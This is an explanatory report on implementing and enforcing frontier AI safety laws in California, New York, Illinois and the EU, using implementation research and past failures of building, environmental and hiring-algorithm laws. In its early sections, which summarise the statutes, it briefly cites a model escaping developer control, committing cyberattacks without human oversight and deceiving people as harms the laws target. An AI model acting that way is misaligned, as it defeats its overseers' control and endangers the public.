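# Implementing and Enforcing AI Safety Laws After They Are Passed

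## What has to happen after an AI safety law is passed?

AI safety laws aim to prevent serious harm by placing duties on the companies that build artificial intelligence. Four of them cover the most capable general models: the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and state laws that California, New York and Illinois adopted in 2025 and 2026. Implementation is everything officials do to put such a law into effect after it passes, including naming and funding a regulator, writing detailed rules, collecting information and applying sanctions. Enforcement is the part of implementation that involves finding violations and making companies comply through orders, penalties or lawsuits.

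The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. They set their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological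 or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The European rules are broader, applying to every "general-purpose AI model", meaning one able to perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they bind companies based outside the EU that place models on its market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes such risk once training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though a provider may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The rules also cover a wider range of risks than California's. Help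 Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Readers can easily pick up an outdated version of these laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced its text. The compute and revenue thresholds come from the amended version (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to a California Legislature analysis, the maximum penalty in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, so any summary that gives the larger figure describes a draft. In Europe, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that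 it did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

The official texts of the other laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and, for European fines, the European Commission's *Article 101*. The frontier provisions, as amended, compare as follows.

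| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
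| Main duties | Framework; transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use; whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | California's duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly independent audit | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
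| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Powers | Review reports; sue for penalties | Review reports; write rules; charge developers for costs; sue for penalties | Review reports; charge fees; obtain redacted audit reports; sue for penalties | Demand information and model access; require mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall a model; impose fines |
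| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market); enforcement powers August 2, 2026 |
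| Text or summary | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission; Wilson Sonsini |

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law as of December 2026, although bills are before Congress and the Trump administration wants a national statute to replace the state laws. For now, states are regulating AI themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the big developers operate in all three states and the texts are largely the same.

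### From signature to changed behaviour

An AI safety law changes what companies do only after a series of steps, and if an early step fails, much of what follows can't work. Officials name and fund a regulator. Someone writes the detailed rules, and the regulator works out which companies the law covers. Those companies send in information, and the regulator has to use it to spot violations. The regulator then seeks or imposes a sanction, and a court may review the case. Companies change their conduct either because of the sanction or because they expected one.

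California assigned the work of carrying out SB 53 to existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's emergency management agency, receives the reports, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits, and the Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions every year. SB 53 does not charge developers for this work, so funding it is left to the state budget. The act's section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, also depends on the budget and takes effect only if legislators appropriate money for it. New York instead divides its new office's costs among the large developers. Illinois also charges them, and its fees can make up a deficit from earlier years. The European Commission had proposed 38 extra staff for the AI Office's enforcement work, but Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July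 that the posts still depended on the 2027 EU budget.

The next step is to write secondary rules, which are the regulations, standards, codes and guidance made under a law to spell out what it requires. Statutes leave a great deal open. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but the act doesn't define "extensively". New York's office may write whatever regulations it needs and may consider new reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services write regulations only on which federal incident-reporting rules can stand in for the state's own. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can enact them. The European Commission has issued guidelines on which models are covered,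 and most providers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties.

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail to developers. It lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. This lets the rules keep up with the technology without a new statute every year, but a company that commits to little in its framework has few commitments it can violate.

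A regulator has to know whom it regulates, which is difficult when the test is training compute, because outsiders cannot observe it directly. Under SB 53, each company determines for itself whether it qualifies, and the act creates no register of those that do. The Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer could verify any new definitions it recommends. New York and Illinois require each large developer to file a disclosure statement with its addresses, major owners and contact people, and both states will publish a list of the filers. The filing requirement does not depend on whether a model is safe in either state. In the EU, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

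Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons. They send incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, and all three states exempt these from public-records requests. Legislators get an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, first due in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, a category that includes loss of control causing injury and some forms of deception by a model. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, developers must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

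Once reports are in, somebody still has to compare what a company did with what it promised to determine whether it broke the law. SB 53 contains no power to enter a developer's premises or test its models. It relies on the companies' filings, reports from the public, and disclosures by safety staff, whom it protects from retaliation. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Commission can go further and demand access to the model itself.

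When officials in the three American states find a violation, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, so the state has to win in court before a company owes anything. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty sections of all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. In the EU, the Commission decides on the fine itself, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and hearing the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

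Companies may change course long before a regulator uses its formal powers. For a year from August 2, 2025, European providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office spent that year discussing with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these discussions technical compliance dialogues. Now that it has formal powers, the office still prefers to start with these dialogues, and may use the powers if talking proves insufficient. How much a provider concedes presumably depends on how likely it thinks the Commission is to use its powers.

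### Output and outcome

Counting what a law has produced is much easier than finding out whether it worked. An output is something a company or regulator produces under the law, such as a published framework, a filed report or a completed audit. An outcome is the change legislators wanted, which here is a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to extra safeguards once a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Posting that framework is an output. If the developer then tests its next model, finds that it can give such help and delays the release until the safeguards work, the developer's conduct has changed, and the outcome is that fewer people can get the help. But a company can also post a framework without reducing the risk, either because it never runs a serious test or because determined users can still get past the safeguards it adds after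 testing.

California's legislators made a similar distinction in the findings of SB 53. They said they intended to create more transparency, and added that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislature adopted nearly identical wording. By that standard, developers could produce every document the laws require while the level of risk stayed the same.

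Not every output is an effect of the law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. A framework on a leading company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law had an effect, because the company might well have posted it anyway. SB 53 did add a legal duty to follow the framework and a ban on materially misleading statements about compliance. Evidence of the law's effect would have to come from what companies do because of these requirements, such as running a test they would otherwise have skipped or holding back a release because their own published threshold required it.

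A law's effect on disasters is nearly impossible to measure over a few years, because the disasters these laws target are supposed to be rare. Suppose a law halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a large success. A year without one would be 99% likely without the law and 99.5% likely with it, so a quiet year is almost no evidence that the law worked. Evaluators have to look at developers' conduct instead, but those numbers can also be misleading. If California's yearly summaries show a rise in critical safety incidents, the cause may be more dangerous models or more candid reporting by developers.

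## Why do well-drafted laws fail in practice?

Since the early 1970s, political scientists have studied the gap between a law's text and its results, a field they call implementation research. Dunlop (2020), in *Implementation Failures as Learning Pathologies*, describes the study of implementation as in many ways the study of policy failure. Researchers who choose cases because something went wrong can explain how laws fail but can't estimate how often. They have proposed several rival explanations for these failures, which lead to different expectations about the new AI laws.

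### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A jobs programme in Oakland, California, made the field famous. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) describes how the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, tried to create permanent jobs for the city's minority residents. Officials feared that Oakland would be the next city to riot after the Watts district of Los Angeles. The agency committed more than $20 million within months to a handful of public works projects and business loans, according to a review of the book, also titled *Implementation* (Wicker, 1973). Oakland looked like a good partner because it had a capable city manager, a port commission known worldwide for container shipping, and detailed plans that local officials had already drawn up.

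*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes one Economic Development Administration (EDA) plan to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal and lease them to a private company, which would then expand and hire minority workers. The plan had funding, local support and little opposition, yet after several years almost nothing had been done. In 1968 the EDA's own representative in the city published a book that presented the venture as a major success, but Wicker, who lived in Oakland, noted that the city still had its unemployment problem that summer.

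Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 30 points that required a decision and about 70 separate agreements that participants had to reach. Even people who supported the project delayed it, because they had other commitments, felt no urgency or lacked the power to act on their own.

The book's best-known argument is that a programme can fail even when each agreement it needs is very likely. If a programme needs *n* independent agreements, each with probability *p*, and one refusal is enough to stop it, the chance of getting them all is *pⁿ*. With 70 agreements at 99% each, that chance is about 50%. At 95% each, it is about 3%, and just 14 agreements are enough to bring it below 50%.

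The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials who hear "no" can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 80% and officials try only once for each of the 70 agreements, the programme has about one chance in six million. With three attempts, each agreement has a 99.2% chance, and the whole programme has about a 57% chance. A fourth attempt raises that to 89%. Bowen also suggested combining several clearances into one package. If each agreement or package had a 95% chance, bundling the 70 agreements into ten packages would raise the programme's chance from 3% to 60%. Officials can also use early agreements to make later ones more likely, or cut the policy down until it needs fewer approvals.

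None of these numbers is a forecast. Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for its probabilities, and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after the fact. Bowen's retries also help less when a refusal reflects a settled position. An official who was too busy in March may well sign in May, but an agency that opposes the project can keep refusing. The arithmetic does explain why delay is normal even among supporters, and why every extra approval makes a project harder to carry out.

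California's SB 53 requires very few approvals. A large developer writes its own frontier AI framework and posts it without waiting for an official to accept it. By Pressman and Wildavsky's reasoning, these frameworks should therefore appear more or less on time. But requiring approval would also have given officials a chance to tell a company that its framework was too weak.

### The view from the top and the view from the front line

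After Oakland, researchers wanted to know how implementation works in general. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, describes the main dispute as one between "top-down" and "bottom-up" schools. Top-down researchers start with the legislature's goals and ask what would make officials and companies carry them out. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian, two political scientists who began publishing on the question around 1980, gave the best-known answer, which textbooks usually set out as six conditions:

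- The law has clear and consistent objectives.
- It rests on a sound causal theory, meaning that the conduct it requires really would bring about the result.
- It structures the process well, with a sympathetic agency, enough money, adequate sanctions and few points at which someone can block it.
- The officials in charge are committed and skilled.
- Interest groups, legislators and the chief executive keep supporting it, and the courts do not obstruct it.
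- Social and economic changes do not undermine its support or its causal theory.

If all six conditions hold, the law should largely achieve its aims, and if one is missing, the list shows where to expect trouble. Even excellent drafting can satisfy only the first three, because the other three depend on people and events after the vote.

SB 53 does poorly on some conditions that its drafters controlled. Its causal theory is that a company will take more care if it must publish its safety commitments and can be sued for breaking them. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for catastrophic risk. The act also gives its agencies new work without dedicated funding. The last condition could be a problem for any AI law, because a theory about how models cause harm may be out of date within a year or two.

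Bottom-up researchers start with the staff who carry out a law. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more cases than they have time for, their goals are vague or contradictory, and their clients usually can't go elsewhere. To cope, they ration their attention and fall back on routines. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy the public actually receives. If he is right, the same statute will produce different results in different offices, new instructions will change little if staff have no time to follow them, and overloaded staff will concentrate on whatever their superiors measure.

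Most frontier AI duties apply to only a few large companies, so officials don't face heavy caseloads, but they still have front-line discretion. Somebody at California's Office of Emergency Services has to decide whether an incident report deserves a follow-up call, and somebody in the Attorney General's office has to decide whether to open a case. Developers' own employees, however, make many of the front-line decisions. When a model does something strange during testing, an employee first judges whether it was a "critical safety incident" under the act. If that employee decides it wasn't, state officials may never hear of it unless a colleague speaks up. Unlike the officials Lipsky described, who worked for the government, this employee works for the company that the report might embarrass.

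Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, argue against building policy around what front-line staff can manage. They accept that these staff have great influence, but they object when researchers turn that observation into advice. If officials plan only around existing organizations, they limit their goals to what those organizations can do with little disruption. Linder and Peters quote an example from the British scholars Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, who point out that if Parliament moved traffic to the other side of the road, nobody would want road users to negotiate when and how to switch. The objection also applies to SB 53, because the law lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds. Developers know their models far better than legislators do, but they also know which thresholds would be easy to meet.

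Najam found that by the mid-1990s the two camps, despite their disagreement, had identified much the same factors. He grouped them into five: the content of the policy, its institutional context, the commitment of those who carry it out, their administrative capacity, and the support or resistance of affected groups. He also concluded that the field was nowhere near a widely accepted causal theory that could predict results. Someone studying a new law can use the five factors as a checklist, but the list doesn't show which will matter most.

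### Ambiguity and conflict

In 1995, the political scientist Richard Matland proposed sorting policies by how ambiguous their goals and methods are and how much conflict they cause. Each combination makes a different factor decisive, so the top-down and bottom-up schools can both be right about different laws.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Administrative implementation.* Resources decide. With enough money, information and staff, results are much the same everywhere. | *Political implementation.* Power decides. People resist, but everyone can see what compliance would look like, so monitoring is fairly easy. |
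| **High ambiguity** | *Experimental implementation.* Local conditions decide. Results vary with who takes part, and the main benefit may be learning. | *Symbolic implementation.* Local coalitions decide. Results vary with the strength of whichever side is organized on the spot. |

A law that is "symbolic" in Matland's sense can still change a great deal in places where its supporters are strong. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016), which looks at Greek higher education, restates his point that the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome when ambiguity and conflict are both high.

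SB 53 falls into more than one cell. Its filing duties belong under administrative implementation, because it is clear whether a company has posted a framework, and posting one costs a large developer very little. The underlying duty to manage catastrophic risk as the framework describes is more difficult. It is highly ambiguous because each company largely defines for itself what the duty involves.

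It is less obvious whether this part of the law involves much conflict. Nobody wants a catastrophe, and the leading developers were publishing frameworks before any statute required them to. Someone who stresses these facts would call SB 53 experimental, and might add that experimenting is sensible when regulators don't yet understand the technology. On this view, companies try different safeguards and report to the state, and everyone involved learns from the results.

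Symbolic implementation is the better classification, because agreement on a goal can hide conflict over what must be sacrificed to reach it. A company can follow a framework with little sacrifice until one of the thresholds requires it to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. The safety staff and the product staff then want incompatible things, and both can cite an ambiguous text in their favor. States and the Trump administration are also in open conflict over whether states should have such laws at all.

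If this classification is right, the relevant "local" arena is the individual company and the state lawyers and outsiders who watch it. SB 53 would then constrain a developer whose safety staff have allies in senior management more than one whose safety staff don't, even though both have the same legal duties. If SB 53 is instead experimental, companies' frameworks should differ at first and then converge on what proved to work, including safeguards that cost money or cause delays. Frameworks alone won't show which account is right, and the most informative cases will be those where a published commitment conflicts with a release date.

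Clearer rules would change the prediction. If New York's new office used its rule-writing power to define a threshold precisely, that part of the law would move into the political cell, where the outcome depends on whether the office has enough power to make developers comply. Developers might resist harder because they could no longer interpret the duty in their own favour, but the office could spot violations more easily.

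### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers opened equal-opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, which personnel managers promoted as the way to satisfy the law. Over time, judges began to accept these structures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, even where hiring and promotion had changed little. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that regulated organizations end up supplying the law's content.

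Symbolic compliance occurs when a company creates the documents and offices that a law requires without changing the behavior the law targets. It doesn't require bad faith, since a manager may sincerely believe that a new committee has solved the problem, and the committee's members may work hard. In Edelman's account, companies are more likely to respond this way when laws are ambiguous, regulate procedures more than results, and are weakly enforced.

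SB 53 has the first two features. It also provides a partial defence by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, so a company that breaks its promises can't answer the Attorney General by pointing out that it has a framework. How much this helps depends on the promise. A company that commits to "regular review by senior staff" can satisfy a judge with the minutes of a meeting, but if it commits to withholding any model that passes a specified test for weapons assistance, the state can check whether it did so.

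The broadest evidence on whether this is happening in the AI industry comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed 161 empirical studies, up to August 2025, of people working in AI companies. "Responsible AI" covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The review found that this work had grown. Before about 2022, it usually depended on individual enthusiasts, and many developers had never tested a model for bias. Later studies describe specialist jobs, standing procedures and routine documentation, which at some companies counts towards employees' performance targets.

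The same review found that the work often lacked substance. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their checks into product schedules, so some could do only superficial evaluations. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. The companies most like Edelman's employers appear in a small group of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. These companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it.

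Like the workers Lipsky described, these employees have too little time and unclear instructions, and they develop routines that let them report the job as done. Deng and colleagues connect this to the work of Edelman and of the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who later observed the same pattern in corporate privacy programmes. They suggest only that something similar "may already be emerging" in AI.

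That caution is right, because 106 of the studies relied mainly on interviews and only two papers reported controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide strong evidence about how practitioners see their work, but only weak evidence about whether that work made anyone safer. Most of them concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and the review lists frontier developers among the places researchers have barely studied. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry from the inside but are also part of it.

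However, many of the papers in the review indicate that companies change their behaviour because they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. Companies wrote internal policies, created specialist roles and set aside money when they expected new rules. Employees who wanted to do more safety or fairness work used the prospect of regulation to persuade their managers, and this worked especially well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. European practitioners were more aware of the issues than others, and often attributed this to the EU's data protection law.

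New policies and job titles are what Edelman found, and the policies may prove nothing about conduct. Staff and budgets are somewhat different, because a company that hires ten people to test models for dangerous abilities has ten people who will notice if it skips the tests and who can object. In Matland's terms, the expected law has strengthened one side of the local coalition. This may be the most important early effect of a statute like SB 53, and a count of fines or lawsuits would hardly capture it.

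The effect may also fade. A manager who funded a safety team because of legal risk has less reason to keep funding it if no enforcement follows. The review draws mostly on one-off interviews and workshops, which can't show whether the effect lasts through a long period without enforcement.

### Is the fault in the drafting or in the execution?

When a law that seems well drafted fails, the people who carried it out may not be the cause. Linder and Peters distinguish three ways for a policy to fail. In an implementation failure, a reasonable policy never takes effect because those in charge undermine it, on purpose or by accident. Linder and Peters suggest that this may be the least common cause. In a design failure, the policy was "crippled at birth", and even the best officials could not have made it work. In the third kind of failure, the policy may achieve its goal, but its side effects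 do more harm than the original problem.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is an example of the wrong design implemented well. Its designers chose social insurance partly because the government already knew how to run it, and the programme ran smoothly. But it relied on patients sharing the costs, which suited younger workers better than retired people who had no way to raise their incomes.

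If a law would not reduce the risk even if officials carried it out perfectly, with every form filed on time and every violation taken to court, the fault is in the drafting.

If a developer publishes a vague framework and follows it to the letter, even a fully funded Attorney General would have no case, so the fault is in the drafting. If a developer publishes a strict framework, breaks it and reports the resulting incident, but nobody reads the report, the law was adequate and its execution failed. Some apparent failures of execution are also drafting faults. For example, California's officials might miss a dangerous test result that a developer concealed because SB 53 gave them no power to inspect. If the incident report went unread because the agency had no money to hire a reader, Sabatier and Mazmanian would blame the legislature, since they count funding as part of a well-structured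 statute.

On this view, many execution failures begin in the text of the law. Linder and Peters add that it is also practical to look there first, because correcting a design before launch is much simpler than changing how organizations behave afterwards. But drafters also need votes, and vague wording often wins them because legislators who disagree can each support a phrase that they read differently. The regulator and the companies then have to fight out the disagreement. California's bill lost nine-tenths of its maximum penalty on the way to passage, and a version with fixed danger thresholds and inspection powers might never have become law. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, similarly criticize treating implementation as a technical matter left over once the goals are set. They argue that this view pays too little attention to ambiguity and conflict, so it can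 only partly explain disappointing results.

Failures caused by a law's side effects are the hardest to blame on anyone. Developers in California can report only the incidents they discover, so a company that tests its models thoroughly will have more to report and explain than one that barely tests them. If the state vigorously pursued every reported incident but had no way to find unreported ones, it would punish the companies that test most thoroughly.

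## How did earlier risk and technology laws fare?

Laws on building safety, pollution, hiring software and personal data have all had problems after they passed, though at different steps between being signed and changing behaviour. Researchers and auditors have documented several of these cases in enough detail to show which step failed. Like most implementation research, their work covers failures more than successes.

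### Building codes without inspectors

*Effective law and regulation for disaster risk reduction* (Picard 2014), a study by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and the United Nations Development Programme, compares how 31 countries use law to limit the damage from earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards. Researchers surveyed the legislation in all 31 countries and studied 14 more closely, also asking officials and others there how the laws worked in practice.

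Twenty-six countries had extensive, binding building codes that covered their whole territory. In nearly all of them, local governments had to approve the buildings, but they often weren't given the money or engineers to do it. Picard names that shortage and a weak "culture of compliance" as the two main obstacles in many lower- and middle-income countries. Several countries had civil or even criminal sanctions for people who neglected their duties, but reportedly used them quite rarely.

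Adding procedure can make matters worse. When permits are slow and expensive, more people build without them, and officials know about fewer buildings. Some countries therefore relax the rules for small houses so that inspectors can spend their time on schools, hospitals and other large structures. The American frontier AI laws similarly place most duties on the largest developers.

Picard also found that governments rarely separate money for prevention from money for disaster response, and that the more urgent work sometimes gets the money. California's Office of Emergency Services also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so its work on AI incident reports could face the same competition for funding.

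The study can't show how many deaths these weaknesses caused. Its organizers chose countries for variety, and the researchers relied on legal texts and the accounts of people involved. They did not measure how many buildings met the code.

Environmental law has a similar history. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2019) reported a 38-fold increase in environmental laws since 1972 and described the failure to fully implement and enforce them as one of the greatest challenges in reducing pollution and protecting species. Agencies were short of money and data, lacked enforcement methods and coordinated poorly, according to Devex's *UN reports failure to enforce environmental laws*. Governments also lacked the political will for enforcement that might affect people's livelihoods, land or profits.

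The number of environmental laws can rise even as rivers get dirtier. For its follow-up, UNEP (2023) surveyed 193 UN member states about their institutions, civic engagement, rights and justice systems as well as their laws.

### Earthquakes in Turkey and Chile

Turkey had a modern building code but repeatedly forgave people who broke it. It tightened its rules after a 1999 earthquake near Istanbul killed more than 17,000 people, and private firms inspected much of the new construction. Until 2019, however, contractors could in practice choose the firm that inspected their work.

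In 2018, shortly before an election, the Turkish government offered an amnesty to people whose buildings violated construction rules. They could pay a fine instead of bringing the buildings up to code, The Independent reported. Earlier governments had made similar offers before elections, but urban planners told Samson and Yackley, in *Erdoğan under fire as shoddy Turkish building standards exposed by earthquake*, that this one was broader than many of those. It covered many illegal buildings whose earthquake resistance nobody had measured, according to Medya News.

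The authorities issued about 3.15 million certificates under the scheme. About 294,000 of them were for buildings in the ten provinces struck by two earthquakes in February 2023, which killed more than 53,000 people in Turkey. The certificate counts come from an official in Istanbul's opposition-run city government, quoted in Duvar English's *2019 video of Erdoğan praising zoning amnesty in quake-hit province goes viral*. But the national government's ministry had already acknowledged in 2018 that half of the country's structures did not follow the regulations. In Istanbul, where a major earthquake is still expected, the mayor said around 317,000 buildings had benefited, according to LSE (2023).

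The amnesties probably weakened the code even for buildings they did not cover. The Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake* counts more than ten since 2001, or roughly one every two years. A builder who expects another has little reason to pay for extra steel today, because leaving it out will probably lead to a fine later.

Chile's earthquake in February 2010 was much stronger, at magnitude 8.8 against 7.8 for the larger Turkish shock. It killed about 525 people, many of them in the tsunami that followed, and very few modern buildings collapsed. Chilean law made the first owner of a new building, usually the developer who sold it, liable for structural defects for ten years. Buyers could sue even if no inspector had visited the site, so developers had a financial reason to hire good engineers.

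The difference in deaths reflects location as well as enforcement, because the Chilean fault broke mostly offshore, while the Turkish faults ran close to cities. The number of amnesty certificates also doesn't show how many of the buildings they covered fell, or how many would have stood if their owners had strengthened them.

Chile has also had several great earthquakes within living memory, so its builders could expect their work to be tested, and its engineers could learn from the buildings that failed. AI regulators lack this advantage because there has been no comparable series of AI catastrophes.

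### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 5, 2023. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

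A few months later, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers for the study *Null Compliance* (2024). They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents from 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could run identical software and have different duties because their recruiters treat the score differently, which outsiders can't see. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have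 decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law.

Researchers could count the employers that had complied but not those that hadn't, because they didn't know how many the law covered. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The team contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

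Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, American regulators and courts may treat the gap as a sign of discrimination. A published audit showing such a gap could help someone sue the employer under other laws, even though Local Law 144 does not ban the tool. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year.

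Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine fell below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the 80% test. Several added that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This pattern is consistent with employers publishing mainly favorable results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Even a published audit may reveal less than it seems to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

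A determined regulator could have investigated employers that posted nothing. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

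Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was even told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. They also report that the department found its 32 companies on lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. So even when the department didn't wait for a complaint, it didn't check employers that hadn't published an audit.

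Sources disagree on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The auditors have the better case, because the department reviewed those 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) notes that its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

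The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But job seekers often can't tell whether a covered tool has assessed them, so a department that waits for them to complain will see few violations even if violations are common. The department accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations in other ways.

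The department has since become more ambitious. According to WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and in September 2026 the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. That month it also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. More staff should help with misrouted calls and careless reviews, but they will still have to work out which employers the law covers, and the current definition makes that difficult.

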